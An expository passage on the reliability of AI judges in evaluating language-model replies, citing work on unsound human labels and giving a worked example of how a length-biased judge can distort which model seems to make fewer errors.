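AI judges make the problem easier to measure, because a developer can run a dozen designs on the same replies for much less money than it would take with people and see how much the results vary. But the spread doesn't show which design is right. Comparing an AI judge with human labels helps only if those labels are sound, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that agreement means little if the human answers were non-attitudes.

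Reiter and colleagues point out that a design that shifts judgements does no harm when a developer only wants to know which of two models is better, as long as the shift is the same for both. Suppose two models each make an error in 10% of their replies, but one writes long replies and the other short ones. A judge who misses half the errors in long replies and none in short ones would still assess 97.5% of all the replies correctly. Yet the developer would conclude that the model with long replies makes half as many errors as the other, and collecting more judgements would only make that conclusion seem more certain.
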